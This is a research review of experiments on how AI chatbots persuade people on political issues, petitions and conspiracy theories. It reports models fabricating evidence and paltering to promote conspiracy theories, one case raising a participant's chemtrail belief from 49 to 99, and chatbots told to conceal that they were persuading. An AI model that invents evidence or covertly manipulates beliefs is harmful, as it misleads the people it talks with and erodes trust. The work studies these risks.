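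The simplest explanation is that errors are a by-product of volume. Pushing a chatbot to produce many new and specific facts makes it both more persuasive and less accurate, but the errors don't add to the persuasion. An operator who wants to persuade people would then have no reason to make a chatbot lie, but might still choose one that makes many false claims because it is the most persuasive available.

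The false claims did not visibly make the chatbots less persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was the most persuasive model in the study despite its errors. This fits Levine's truth-default theory, but it doesn't rule out that users were vigilant, because the information prompt instructed the model to look for facts that users were unlikely to know and so could not check from memory.

### Voters and a chatbot without facts

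If facts make chatbots persuasive, chatbots should persuade less without them. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this during real election campaigns. People in the United States, Canada and Poland talked with a model that promoted one of the two leading candidates for national office, and said before and afterwards how they would vote. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

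The effects on how people said they would vote were largest in Canada and Poland:

| Election | Right-leaning candidate | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump: 2.2 points | Kamala Harris: 3.1 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre: 9.8 points | Mark Carney: 8.4 points |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki: 6.3 points | Rafał Trzaskowski: 9.5 points |

Each figure compares people whose chatbot promoted that candidate with people whose chatbot promoted the opponent. It therefore combines persuasion in both directions, and would probably be smaller if the comparison group had had a neutral conversation. The effects in the United States may be lower because most voters had already made up their minds about Trump and Harris.

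In Canada and Poland, some participants talked to a chatbot that was told not to use facts and evidence. The result was clearest among Canadians whose chatbot promoted Poilievre. The share who intended to vote for him rose by 7.2 percentage points over the conversation when the chatbot could use facts, and by 2.5 points when it was told not to.

But the instruction made no significant difference to voting intentions when the chatbot promoted Carney or either Polish candidate. Alone, this would be weak support for the importance of facts. The vote question may have been too coarse to detect a difference, since a voter who warms to a candidate without switching sides gives the same answer as before. The Polish participants were also divided among four versions of the chatbot, leaving fewer people in each comparison.

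Lin and colleagues' experiment also can't show whether 25 claims persuade better than 10, because it compares a chatbot that uses facts with one that avoids them. Barring facts changes the conversation in other ways too. A voter who asks for evidence and gets a general remark about leadership may conclude that the candidate has no good record to point to.

The models that promoted right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, Nature Asia reports, although the researchers had told them to be truthful. In a commentary published with the study, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know". Fact-checking errors could also contribute, because a program trained on the same kind of text as the chatbot might have the same gaps and wrongly give a low rating to a true claim that few of its sources mention.

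The chatbots for the right-leaning candidates were less accurate, but they had no consistent advantage in persuasion and no clear disadvantage. If falsehood persuaded, those candidates should have gained more from their chatbots than their opponents did. They gained slightly more in Canada and less in the other two countries, and in each country the intervals for the two candidates overlap widely. The comparison is rough because the candidates differed in much more than their chatbots' accuracy.

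Participants in both sets of experiments were paid or had at least agreed to take part, so they were probably more patient than ordinary voters. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert raised this problem with Hackenburg and colleagues' study, along with its restriction to one country. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have a long, fact-filled political discussion with a chatbot, and the eight-week experiment supports their doubt.

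### The same prompt on a newer model

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. In July 2026, for their study of notices, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave the same information prompt to a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-terra. They fact-checked its 1,500 conversations using Hackenburg and colleagues' procedure and found that 95.7% of the 12,681 claims were accurate.

| | GPT-4o (March 2025), information prompt | GPT-4o (March 2025), other prompts | GPT-5.6-terra, information prompt |
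|---|---|---|---|
| Average claims per conversation | more than 25 | fewer than 10 | 8.5 |
| Accurate claims | 62% | 78% | 95.7% |

The newer model was clearly wrong less often than the remaining 4.3% suggests. Of its 545 claims that did not count as accurate, 284 scored exactly 50, which may mean only that the program's check was inconclusive. Only 249 claims, or 2% of the total, scored 20 or lower. Accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 99.3% across the 60 issues.

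Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that newer models may be able to provide more information without losing as much accuracy. The evidence is strong for greater accuracy but not for more information. They compare GPT-5.6-terra's 2.01 claims per message with the 0.70 in the earlier study, and consider the newer model the most obvious reason for the increase. But the 0.70 is an average over every model and all eight prompts, including those that told the model to tell stories or listen. With the information prompt, GPT-4o made about three times as many claims per conversation as GPT-5.6-terra. The 2026 conversations were shorter, with about four chatbot messages instead of seven, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

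GPT-5.6-terra may therefore be accurate partly because it makes fewer claims. That can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4o was only 78% accurate with the prompts that produced fewer than ten claims. Nobody has yet published a test of whether a 2026 model stays accurate when pushed to make 25 claims per conversation.

The newer model was still persuasive, producing the raw shift of 12.6 points mentioned earlier, although Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had chosen the issues because people were easy to persuade on them. It made so few errors that falsehood can't have been the main cause. This is better evidence than the fabrication test that a chatbot doesn't need false claims to change people's minds.

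Greater accuracy also makes it harder for users to detect a persuasive chatbot by checking its facts. Someone who checked three random claims from the information-prompted GPT-4o would have about a 76% chance of finding at least one inaccurate claim (1 − 0.62³), compared with about 12% for GPT-5.6-terra. The newer model was this accurate while arguing for 27 statements that leaned Conservative and 23 that leaned Labour, so a user who finds that every claim is accurate has learned very little about whether the other side has an equally good case.

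## AI against debaters and canvassers

The 2025 experiments compared chatbots with each other. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared chatbots with competitive debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. They also slowed an AI to human writing speed, which reduced the number of claims it could make without changing the model or its basic strategy.

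### The contest

Participants rated one of ten British policy proposals, such as raising the state pension age, and then discussed it by text with a human or an AI, without being told which. The AI was one of several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and used the information prompt from the 2025 study.

The human persuaders were strong. The best lay persuaders were selected through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which issues to argue and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The 19 canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The top performer in each of these groups won £1,000.

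| Human persuaders | Persuasive effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best laypeople from the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The most persuasive person, a coached debater, moved opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI did. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups.

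Typing suits a language model better than it suits a canvasser, who can normally use tone of voice and facial expressions. Participants were also paid to take part. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, concludes that AI's lead over professionals probably does not extend outside the lab.

### An AI held to human speed

In the first round, a debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close this gap by changing the conditions for both the debaters and the AI.

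The researchers first invited 43 of the debaters back for eight hours of coaching. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more fact-checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

The researchers also held the AI back. Delaying its replies by about 92 seconds was simple, but the models only loosely followed instructions about length. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day so that its average over the whole experiment would match the debaters'. If *E* is the debaters' average, *M* the model's average so far and *p* the share of the data already collected, the next target is

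target = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

Suppose the goal is an average of 51 words, and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the data. Its next target is (51 − 24)/0.6, or 45 words.

Under these limits, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and no longer outperformed the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI did 4.2 points better than the slowed one.

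Participants also rated their partner on seven qualities. The slowed AI's ratings fell most for the strength of its arguments and how much people felt they had learned, by about 11.8 points each. Ratings for feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by 6.8 and 6.4 points, but people found the slowed AI 7.5 points more humanlike. These ratings suggest that it was less persuasive mainly because it gave less information.

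But the restrictions changed length, delay and the number of claims together, so the 4.2 points can't be attributed to any one of them. A typical conversation with the slowed AI had 6.4 exchanges, so people spent nearly ten minutes waiting, and some may have stopped paying attention. A 51-word reply also leaves little room to explain why a fact matters or to answer an objection. To separate the three effects, researchers would need to test a chatbot that gives short replies immediately, another that gives long replies after a delay, and a third that gives 294-word replies with few claims.

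The drop was smaller than the 2025 study would predict. That study estimated that each additional claim added 0.30 points, so using 25 fewer claims should have lowered the effect by 7.5 points. The actual drop was 0.17 points per claim, even if the missing claims account for all of it. Extra claims probably have diminishing returns, so going from 5 to 10 matters more than going from 32 to 37.

The number of claims explains less well why the coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed AI. The published percentages imply that the debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, fewer than half as many as the slowed AI. Perhaps they chose their points better or benefited from rapport. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, humans came out 1.4 points ahead of AI if the slowed AI was included (interval −0.1 to 3.0) and 0.9 points behind if it was left out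 (−3.0 to 1.1). Neither difference is statistically significant. The number of claims can therefore account for most of the AI's advantage, but skills that a claim count misses may also matter.

### All claims or only the true ones

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared 13 conditions, each a group of human persuaders or a version of the AI. Conditions with more claims per conversation had larger persuasive effects. The fit was close (*R*² = 0.89), but weaker when they counted only accurate claims (*R*² = 0.75).

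Suppose two chatbots each make 40 claims. The first gets 90% of them right and the second 60%. If users discount false claims, the first should persuade better, because it makes 36 accurate claims and the second makes only 24. If users respond to true and false claims alike, the two should persuade equally well, and the total number of claims would predict persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The 13 conditions look more like the second case. Their accuracy varied enough to make the comparison meaningful, since some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

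Thirteen points are very few. If the conditions are treated as independent, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.97 for the first *R*² and 0.36 to 0.92 for the second. Both counts come from the same conditions, so the difference between the two *R*² values is more certain than the overlapping intervals suggest, but one or two unusual models could have produced it. The result is good evidence against the idea that only true claims persuade, but it is too weak to show that a false claim is exactly as persuasive as a true one.

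The figure of 0.89 also describes averages. Most conditions include hundreds of conversations, so individual differences largely cancel out, and the number of claims would predict one person's change of mind far less well. Nobody assigned the number of claims at random, either. An AI that makes 37 claims also writes more words than a debater, types faster and makes fewer spelling mistakes, and any of these could help it persuade.

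The relationship also held among the human persuaders alone, again with an *R*² of 0.89, though there were only a handful of groups. The year before, Jillian Fisher, who led the study of partisan chatbots, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that nobody knew why reciting facts makes chatbots more persuasive but not humans. The newer data suggest that facts may help humans too, but that humans can't type enough of them.

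### Whether people suspected the false claims

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether people have a vague sense that something is wrong even if they respond to false claims as they do to true ones. They found a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied.

A correlation of that size is almost useless as a warning. Squaring it shows that the share of false claims accounts for 0.25% of the variation in suspicion. If both measures followed bell curves, then of two persuaders picked at random, the one with the larger share of false claims would seem more dishonest about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

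False claims were also linked to a feeling of learning as strongly as true claims were, so people felt they had learned about as much from a conversation full of errors as they would have from an equally dense, accurate one. This is the clearest evidence so far that perceived accuracy, how true the user takes the claims to be, can be almost completely unrelated to claim accuracy.

The question about lying was an imperfect measure of perceived accuracy because lying requires intent. Someone who noticed a wrong date might think it was an honest mistake and still rate the partner well. The automatic fact-checker also makes errors, and any noise in its scores would pull the correlation towards zero. But even if noise had halved the correlation, its true value would be only 0.10, and noise can't explain why false claims were correlated with feelings of learning.

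Most British adults know something about the monarchy or immigration, so the topics should have given people a fair chance, although the information prompt again favoured facts they were unlikely to know. Prior knowledge made only a modest difference. The AI led humans by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 among those who knew more.

The result fits Levine's truth-default theory, but it doesn't show that people would believe any claim. A persuader who said something obviously false, such as that the state pension age was 40, would presumably have been less persuasive.

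### Three explanations for the power of many claims

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why making more claims persuades people. Each describes a different process in the listener's mind, and all three could work with false claims as well as true ones.

Each claim might persuade a little. Someone considering a higher pension age might hear about life expectancy, then the cost of pensions, then what other countries do, and support the change slightly more each time. Later claims may have less effect because they overlap with earlier ones.

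Alternatively, most claims might have no effect while one persuades the listener. A listener may be indifferent to the public finances but care a great deal about a parent who wanted to keep working. If each claim has a 5% chance of being the one that matters, the chance that at least one succeeds with *n* claims is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 46% for 12 claims and 85% for 37. If so, making more claims helps the AI because it doesn't know in advance which one a person will care about.

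People may also assume a case is strong because it contains so many pieces of evidence, without weighing each one. Petty and Cacioppo's argument-counting experiments studied this cue.

All three explanations can produce diminishing returns, so diminishing returns can't show which one is right. The other evidence is mixed. In the 2025 study, tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. But the tailoring may have been poor at predicting which argument would matter to someone, and the reward model's success in choosing persuasive replies suggests that the choice of claims matters.

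An experiment could separate the explanations by fixing the length and speed of the conversation and changing only the claims. The researchers would prepare a bank of 30 true claims for each issue and ask participants beforehand what they care about. Every group would read the same number of words, with neutral background text making up the difference:

| What the chatbot presents | If each claim adds a little | If one claim hits home | If the number is a signal |
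|---|---|---|---|
| 10 claims chosen at random | Small effect | Small effect | Small effect |
| All 30 claims | Large effect | Large effect | Large effect |
| The 10 claims that best match what the user cares about | Slightly more than 10 random claims | Nearly as much as 30 | Same as 10 random claims |
| 10 random claims, after announcing that there are 30 | Same as 10 random claims | Same as 10 random claims | Nearly as much as 30 |

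More than one explanation may be true, in which case the results for the last two groups would both fall somewhere in between. Knowing which explanation is right would also help in protecting people. If people take the number of facts as a sign that a position is well supported, telling them that a language model can produce 30 supporting facts for almost any position might weaken that effect. The same advice would do little for someone persuaded by a single claim that addressed their particular concerns.

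### Whether fact-heavy persuasion informs people

In the essay *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford argues that the 2025 studies are good news for human reason. The models persuaded people by giving evidence and making arguments, as people do with each other, and the psychological tricks that many had feared were less effective. Stafford compares worrying about chatbots to worrying about books, which can also contain lies but have not made it possible to persuade anyone of anything. If models start to spread falsehoods, Stafford expects people to trust them less and so be less persuaded by them.

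Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that an AI that delivers more information could leave citizens better informed, if the information is accurate. They add that AI should be compared with the persuasion it replaces, much of which is itself selective or misleading. Someone who talks with one of the more accurate models instead of a human campaigner may well come away with fewer false beliefs.

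Stafford's argument is weakest where it relies on self-correction. People can withdraw their trust from an unreliable model only if they find out that it is unreliable, and a correlation of 0.05 means they can hardly ever tell from the conversation itself. Reviewers and rival authors read the same book as everyone else, whereas a chatbot's claims usually have one reader, the person it is trying to persuade. Trust could still fall if journalists or fact-checkers published a model's error rate.

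Suppose a model makes 37 claims and gets 90% of them right. The user takes in about 33 true claims and four false ones, and can't tell which are which. Whether this leaves the user informed depends on what the four false claims are about. Even if all 37 were true, they would all support one side of the argument. The hopeful reading is right that people respond to evidence, but they don't reliably separate good evidence from bad, so any benefit they get depends on who builds and instructs the model.

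### How much survived after months

The AI's persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points, about 15% of the original shift, when Hackenburg and colleagues measured it again months later. In the 2025 study, people who talked with GPT-4o kept about 40% of the original shift after one month.

The drop counts against the idea that people changed their minds by thinking carefully about the evidence, because Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts that attitudes formed that way will last. It is easier to explain if many people were impressed by the number of claims. But they may also have weighed the facts carefully and then forgotten them, or gone back to newspapers and friends who argued the other way.

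Because changes in opinion fade, a campaign's conversation with a voter in the spring would have little effect on an autumn election, while one on the eve of the vote could keep most of its effect. People may still believe the false claims after the change in opinion fades. In Velez and colleagues' test on social media, a belief about what scientists think outlasted the change in opinion that came with it.

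### Changing minds and getting people to act

Facts that raise people's agreement on a rating scale are less useful for getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. They instructed the chatbots not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. A signature counted only if the person entered a name and email address and completed the form.

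A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Of the eight strategies compared in the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best at increasing support for the petition but the worst at getting signatures, raising the share who signed by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

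The feeling of having learned something also predicted gains in support but not in signatures. Across conditions, its correlation with gains in support was 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second, compared with −0.15 and −0.16 for gains in signatures.

One reason may be that the two outcomes involve different people. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters. Someone who already wants a ban on cruel farming practices doesn't need more facts about farming, but may need a push to sign.

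Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a strategy's effect on support and its effect on signing. This is weak evidence because the first experiment had only 15 conditions and the second eight. With a correlation of 0.05 across 15 conditions, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The ranking of strategies is better evidence, though presenting facts still produced more than two thirds as many extra signatures as the best strategy.

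The kind of fact may matter more than the quantity. In the last of the experiments against human experts, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate to the charity. They told the AI to focus on what a donation achieves instead of giving many facts about children in need. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 17 pence per person and the canvassers by 6 pence. Participants also rated the AI higher for helping them plan to give and for drawing them into a commitment, although its instructions mentioned neither.

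## A chatbot that argues for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories can be used to test whether a chatbot persuades better when it argues for the truth. The political experiments couldn't test this, because neither side of a debate about the pension age is simply false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had the same models argue for a theory with some people and against it with others. A fact-checking program rated 91% of the participants' theories false and 2% true. If people can tell sound evidence from unsound, the chatbot should be more persuasive when it argues against the theory.

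The first version of the paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, appeared in January and covered three experiments with 2,724 people. The July revision added a fourth experiment, which brought the total to 3,996 Americans.

### Earlier work on debunking

Until then, researchers had mostly tested whether chatbots could talk people out of conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and why, and a chatbot argued against their reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Talking to AI can reduce conspiracy beliefs*. A professional fact-checker found 99.2% of the chatbot's claims accurate, and the conversations did not change beliefs about real conspiracies.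 The drop in belief conflicted with a common explanation in psychology, that people adopt conspiracy theories to satisfy needs such as a desire for certainty or control, because counterevidence would not change those needs.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) looked for the cause by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Participants' belief at the start averaged about 82 on a scale from 0 to 100.

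| Version of the debunking chatbot | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Argued with facts and reasons | 10.9 points |
| Had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| Gave replies about half as long | 13.8 points |
| Took part in what participants thought was a debate | 11.9 points |
| Told people beforehand that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Had instructions to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 points |

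Only the version without facts did clearly worse. It still said the theory was false, but relied more on stories and appeals to empathy. The other comparisons could have missed differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, so telling people about the chatbot's aim may have made it slightly less persuasive.

The results for short replies fit poorly with the idea that persuasion grows with the number of claims. Short replies gave people 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2. At 0.30 points per claim, the estimate from the 2025 political study, belief should have fallen by about 2.6 points less. Instead it fell by an estimated 2.7 points more, with a 95% interval from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more. Perhaps the model kept the evidence that best answered each person's reasons and dropped the rest.

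A second experiment replaced the conversation with a single message written for the individual. The message lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a conversation and 1.4 for a chat about an unrelated subject such as cats and dogs. The messenger also seems to matter little. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people in which debunking worked equally well whether researchers presented the chatbot as an AI or as a human expert.

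The method also works on beliefs tied to party politics. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election, and their confidence in those claims fell. According to Velez and colleagues, the *AI Trials Observatory*, a November 2026 review by Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg, found that conspiracy belief fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials.

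These experiments show that factual claims help persuade people, but not that the claims have to be true. The debunking chatbot gave a lot of relevant evidence and was also right. A chatbot that made as many relevant claims but was wrong might have been equally persuasive.

### The same model on both sides

For the two-sided experiments, Costello and colleagues recruited people who were undecided about a conspiracy theory. Each participant named the theory and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it. Only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100 could continue. Comparing the conversion of committed believers with that of committed sceptics would not have been a fair test, because the two groups differ in many ways.

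The researchers then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that promoted the theory or one that debunked it. Both versions could invent evidence, except in the third experiment, where the researchers required them to argue truthfully. A typical conversation in these three experiments lasted five to six minutes, and participants sent four or five messages.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, promoting | Change in belief, debunking | False claims, promoting | False claims, debunking |
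|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard safeguards | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard safeguards, true claims only | +4.55 points | −10.98 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first experiment, with 1,092 people and a model whose safeguards had been removed, promoting a theory worked about as well as debunking it. The difference of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance. The second experiment used the version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that was public at the time, and its 814 participants changed their beliefs by similar amounts. The standard safeguards hardly restrained the model, which argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to.

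These experiments had no control group that had a neutral chat, so the figures include any change in belief that the chatbot didn't cause. That matters less than usual, because belief hardly changed in earlier experiments when people talked about something else.

One participant in the second experiment was unsure whether the government spreads "chemtrails", supposed chemicals in the trails behind aircraft, to control people's behaviour. They rated their belief at 49. GPT-4o supported the theory with invented evidence, and the participant's messages went from mild concern to a call to stand up to those in power. Afterwards they rated their belief at 99. The rating dropped to 10 after a second conversation, which included the correction that the trails are condensation. The initial 50-point rise was extreme, at more than four times the average.

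Belief in the conspiracy theories rose by 13.6 points, or about 14% of the full scale, while opinion on basic income moved by about 12% in the overt conversation. The difference is much larger in standard deviations, 1.19 compared with 0.36, because the entry rule limited starting belief in the conspiracy theories to the middle of the scale, which made the standard deviation small.

### How people rated the chatbot that misled them

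After the conversation, participants judged the chatbot. These are the averages from the first experiment:

| Measure | Promoting the theory | Debunking it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave new information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Strength of arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Adversarial (−2) to collaborative (2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Unbiased to biased (five-point scale centred on 0) | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Increase in trust in AI (seven-point scale) | 0.52 | 0.37 |

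People rated the chatbot that argued for conspiracy theories as more informative, better argued and less adversarial than the one that argued against them. If the ratings followed bell curves, a randomly chosen person who had talked with the first chatbot would have given a more favorable rating than a randomly chosen person who had talked with the second about 60% of the time on each measure, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Trust in AI rose after both conversations, but more after the one promoting conspiracy theories. The second experiment produced the same pattern, although the difference in trust was no longer statistically significant.

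Costello and colleagues suggest that the chatbot promoting conspiracy theories seemed more informative because its claims were surprising. A surprising claim gives people more new information than a familiar one, and most Americans already know the official account of the moon landing. Invented evidence has a further advantage because nobody can have heard it before.

They attribute the friendlier ratings to agreement. Participants had picked a theory they found partly credible, so the promoting chatbot supported their judgement while the debunking one challenged it. That is plausible, but the average starting belief was only 55, so many participants leaned towards doubt. If agreement explains the ratings, those participants should have found the debunking chatbot more collaborative. Comparing them with participants who leaned towards belief would test this.

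The bias rating comes closest to measuring whether participants noticed they were being persuaded, and it barely differed between the two chatbots in either experiment. That was reasonable in one sense, because both chatbots had been told to argue one side. But participants apparently didn't notice that the promoting chatbot was making far more things up. With standard safeguards, its claims were false about five times as often as the debunking chatbot's, yet people rated its arguments as stronger. Nobody asked participants directly whether the chatbot had lied, but people who suspected it of inventing evidence would probably not have praised its arguments.

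They also had some reason to be careful. The consent form had told them that information in the study might not be accurate.

The paper is less clear about ratings in the later experiments. In a comparison that pools all four experiments, participants rated the debunking chatbot 0.23 standard deviations higher. This conflicts with the separate results above and with the paper's discussion, so the finding is secure only for the first two experiments.

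### An instruction to use only true claims

In the third experiment, 818 people talked with the standard GPT-4o, this time instructed to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" while still trying to persuade. With this instruction, the share of the promoting chatbot's claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.55. Debunking remained about as effective as before.

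In 14.8% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't really argue for it, and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, which lowered the average and explains some of the reduction.

Costello and colleagues attribute the weaker effect largely to these conversations, but judging from their figures, the conversations account for a little less than half of it. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was about 7.6 points, or 64% of what it was without the instruction. The average would therefore have dropped by more than 4 points even if the model had never switched sides, and the switching lowered it by another 3. The split is approximate, because the model may have switched mostly on the theories that were hardest to defend.

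The comparison is also between two separately recruited groups, and participants in the third experiment were on average 11 years younger than those in the second. These differences probably don't explain the result, because age did not reliably predict how much people changed their minds, and debunking worked about equally well in both groups.

Such an instruction would not stop an operator who wanted to mislead people, because the operator could remove it. Costello and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. It shows that GPT-4o could distinguish true claims from false ones well enough to change its behaviour, but used both without the instruction.

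### How true claims support a false belief

Even the truthful version raised belief in theories that were nearly all false. In the first two experiments, most claims by the chatbot arguing for the theories were also accurate. In the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, close to the averages for all conversations.

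Costello and colleagues call this paltering, a form of one-sided framing that uses true statements to mislead. A chatbot arguing for chemtrails could truthfully say that governments have seeded clouds to make rain, that some aircraft trails last for hours and that officials have concealed experiments on the public. None of this is evidence that today's airliners are spraying anything, but a listener may combine these facts and conclude that they are, without the chatbot saying so.

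The accurate conversations seem to support the political study's finding that telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive. However, the truth-only instruction weakened the chatbot even when it kept arguing for the theory, which suggests that false claims do help. The two results are compatible if false claims help more when less true evidence is available. Most tax policies have good true arguments on both sides, so a model gains little by inventing more, whereas a false theory has less true evidence to support it.

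The truth-only experiment is also the stronger test because its instruction to be truthful changed the share of false claims by 17 percentage points, while the instruction to fabricate in the political study changed it by only 2.5.

But false claims may not account for the whole loss. The model made about 12 substantive claims per conversation with or without the instruction, so the number of false ones fell from roughly three to fewer than one. If that drop alone explains the 4-point loss, each false claim added about 2 points, many times the effect of an average claim in the political studies. A few invented documents or witnesses might have that large an effect. It seems at least as likely that the instruction also led the model to add caveats that made it sound less confident.

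The conversations with the most accurate claims can't settle this, because the models weren't randomly assigned to be accurate in them. Some theories have more true evidence in their favour, which would make the chatbot both more accurate and more convincing.

### Four newer models

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people each talked to one of four models that were among the most advanced at the time. All four had their normal safeguards and were allowed to invent evidence.

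| Model | Argued for the theory when instructed to | False claims when promoting | Change in belief when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

Claude, Grok and Gemini were considerably more persuasive than GPT-4o had been. They also wrote about twice as much, an average of 2,580 words per conversation across the four models. Debunking theories lowered belief by 17.1 points with Claude, 18.5 with Grok and 25.3 with Gemini. Averaged over these three models, promoting theories raised belief by 20.1 points and debunking lowered it by 20.3.

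The model with the fewest false claims had the largest promoting effect. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Gemini's average was lower partly because it argued for the theory less often. Still, a chatbot evidently doesn't become more convincing just by making more false claims. The percentages also overstate how much evidence the models invented, because they count statements of the theory itself, which are false if the theory is false.

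When told to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. As a result, the people it was supposed to convince ended up less convinced. Costello and colleagues take this as evidence that a powerful model can resist such instructions, and they take the other three models' behavior as evidence that companies have to design for this resistance deliberately. Refusal varies by model version, so these figures are weak evidence of how the companies' later models behave.

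Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in either direction, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Political views made no reliable difference, but the topic did. The gap in belief between the promoting and debunking groups was 38.7 points for theories that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, but 18.3 for a cover-up at Area 51, a secret military base in Nevada. The role of trust makes the earlier ratings more worrying. If a misleading conversation raises trust in AI and the increase lasts, it could make people easier to persuade the next time, though nobody has tested this.

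### What people would post

Believing a theory turned out to be quite different from spreading it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share each one. Five language models then scored whether each post supported the theory.

Debunking the theory lowered the proportion of people who would probably share a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points, and raised the proportion who would post against it by 22.2 points. Promoting it had much less effect. Claude and Grok increased the proportion who would post in favour by 8.8 and 8.5 points, though either increase could be due to chance, and Gemini had a smaller effect than both.

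Costello and colleagues calculate that debunking had 28 times as much effect on posting as promotion did. Most of that ratio comes from GPT-5.2, which debunked theories in both groups. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, the ratio was about three.

They think that people are more cautious about what they share than about what they privately believe, because passing on something false can damage their reputation. In line with this, the difference remained among participants whose beliefs had not moved towards the chatbot's side. A conversation that raises doubts may stop someone posting even if it doesn't change their mind. But the posts were imaginary, and a belief can do harm without being shared, for instance by leading someone to refuse a vaccine.

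### Whether the truth has an advantage

The similar averages are the main evidence against a truth advantage, and they held for GPT-4o with and without safeguards and for three newer models combined. Costello and colleagues still see some signs of a truth advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of the debunking group moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of the promoting group. The averages were similar because more people in the promoting group made small shifts. Promotion may have persuaded many people that the theory could be partly true, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to drop it altogether.

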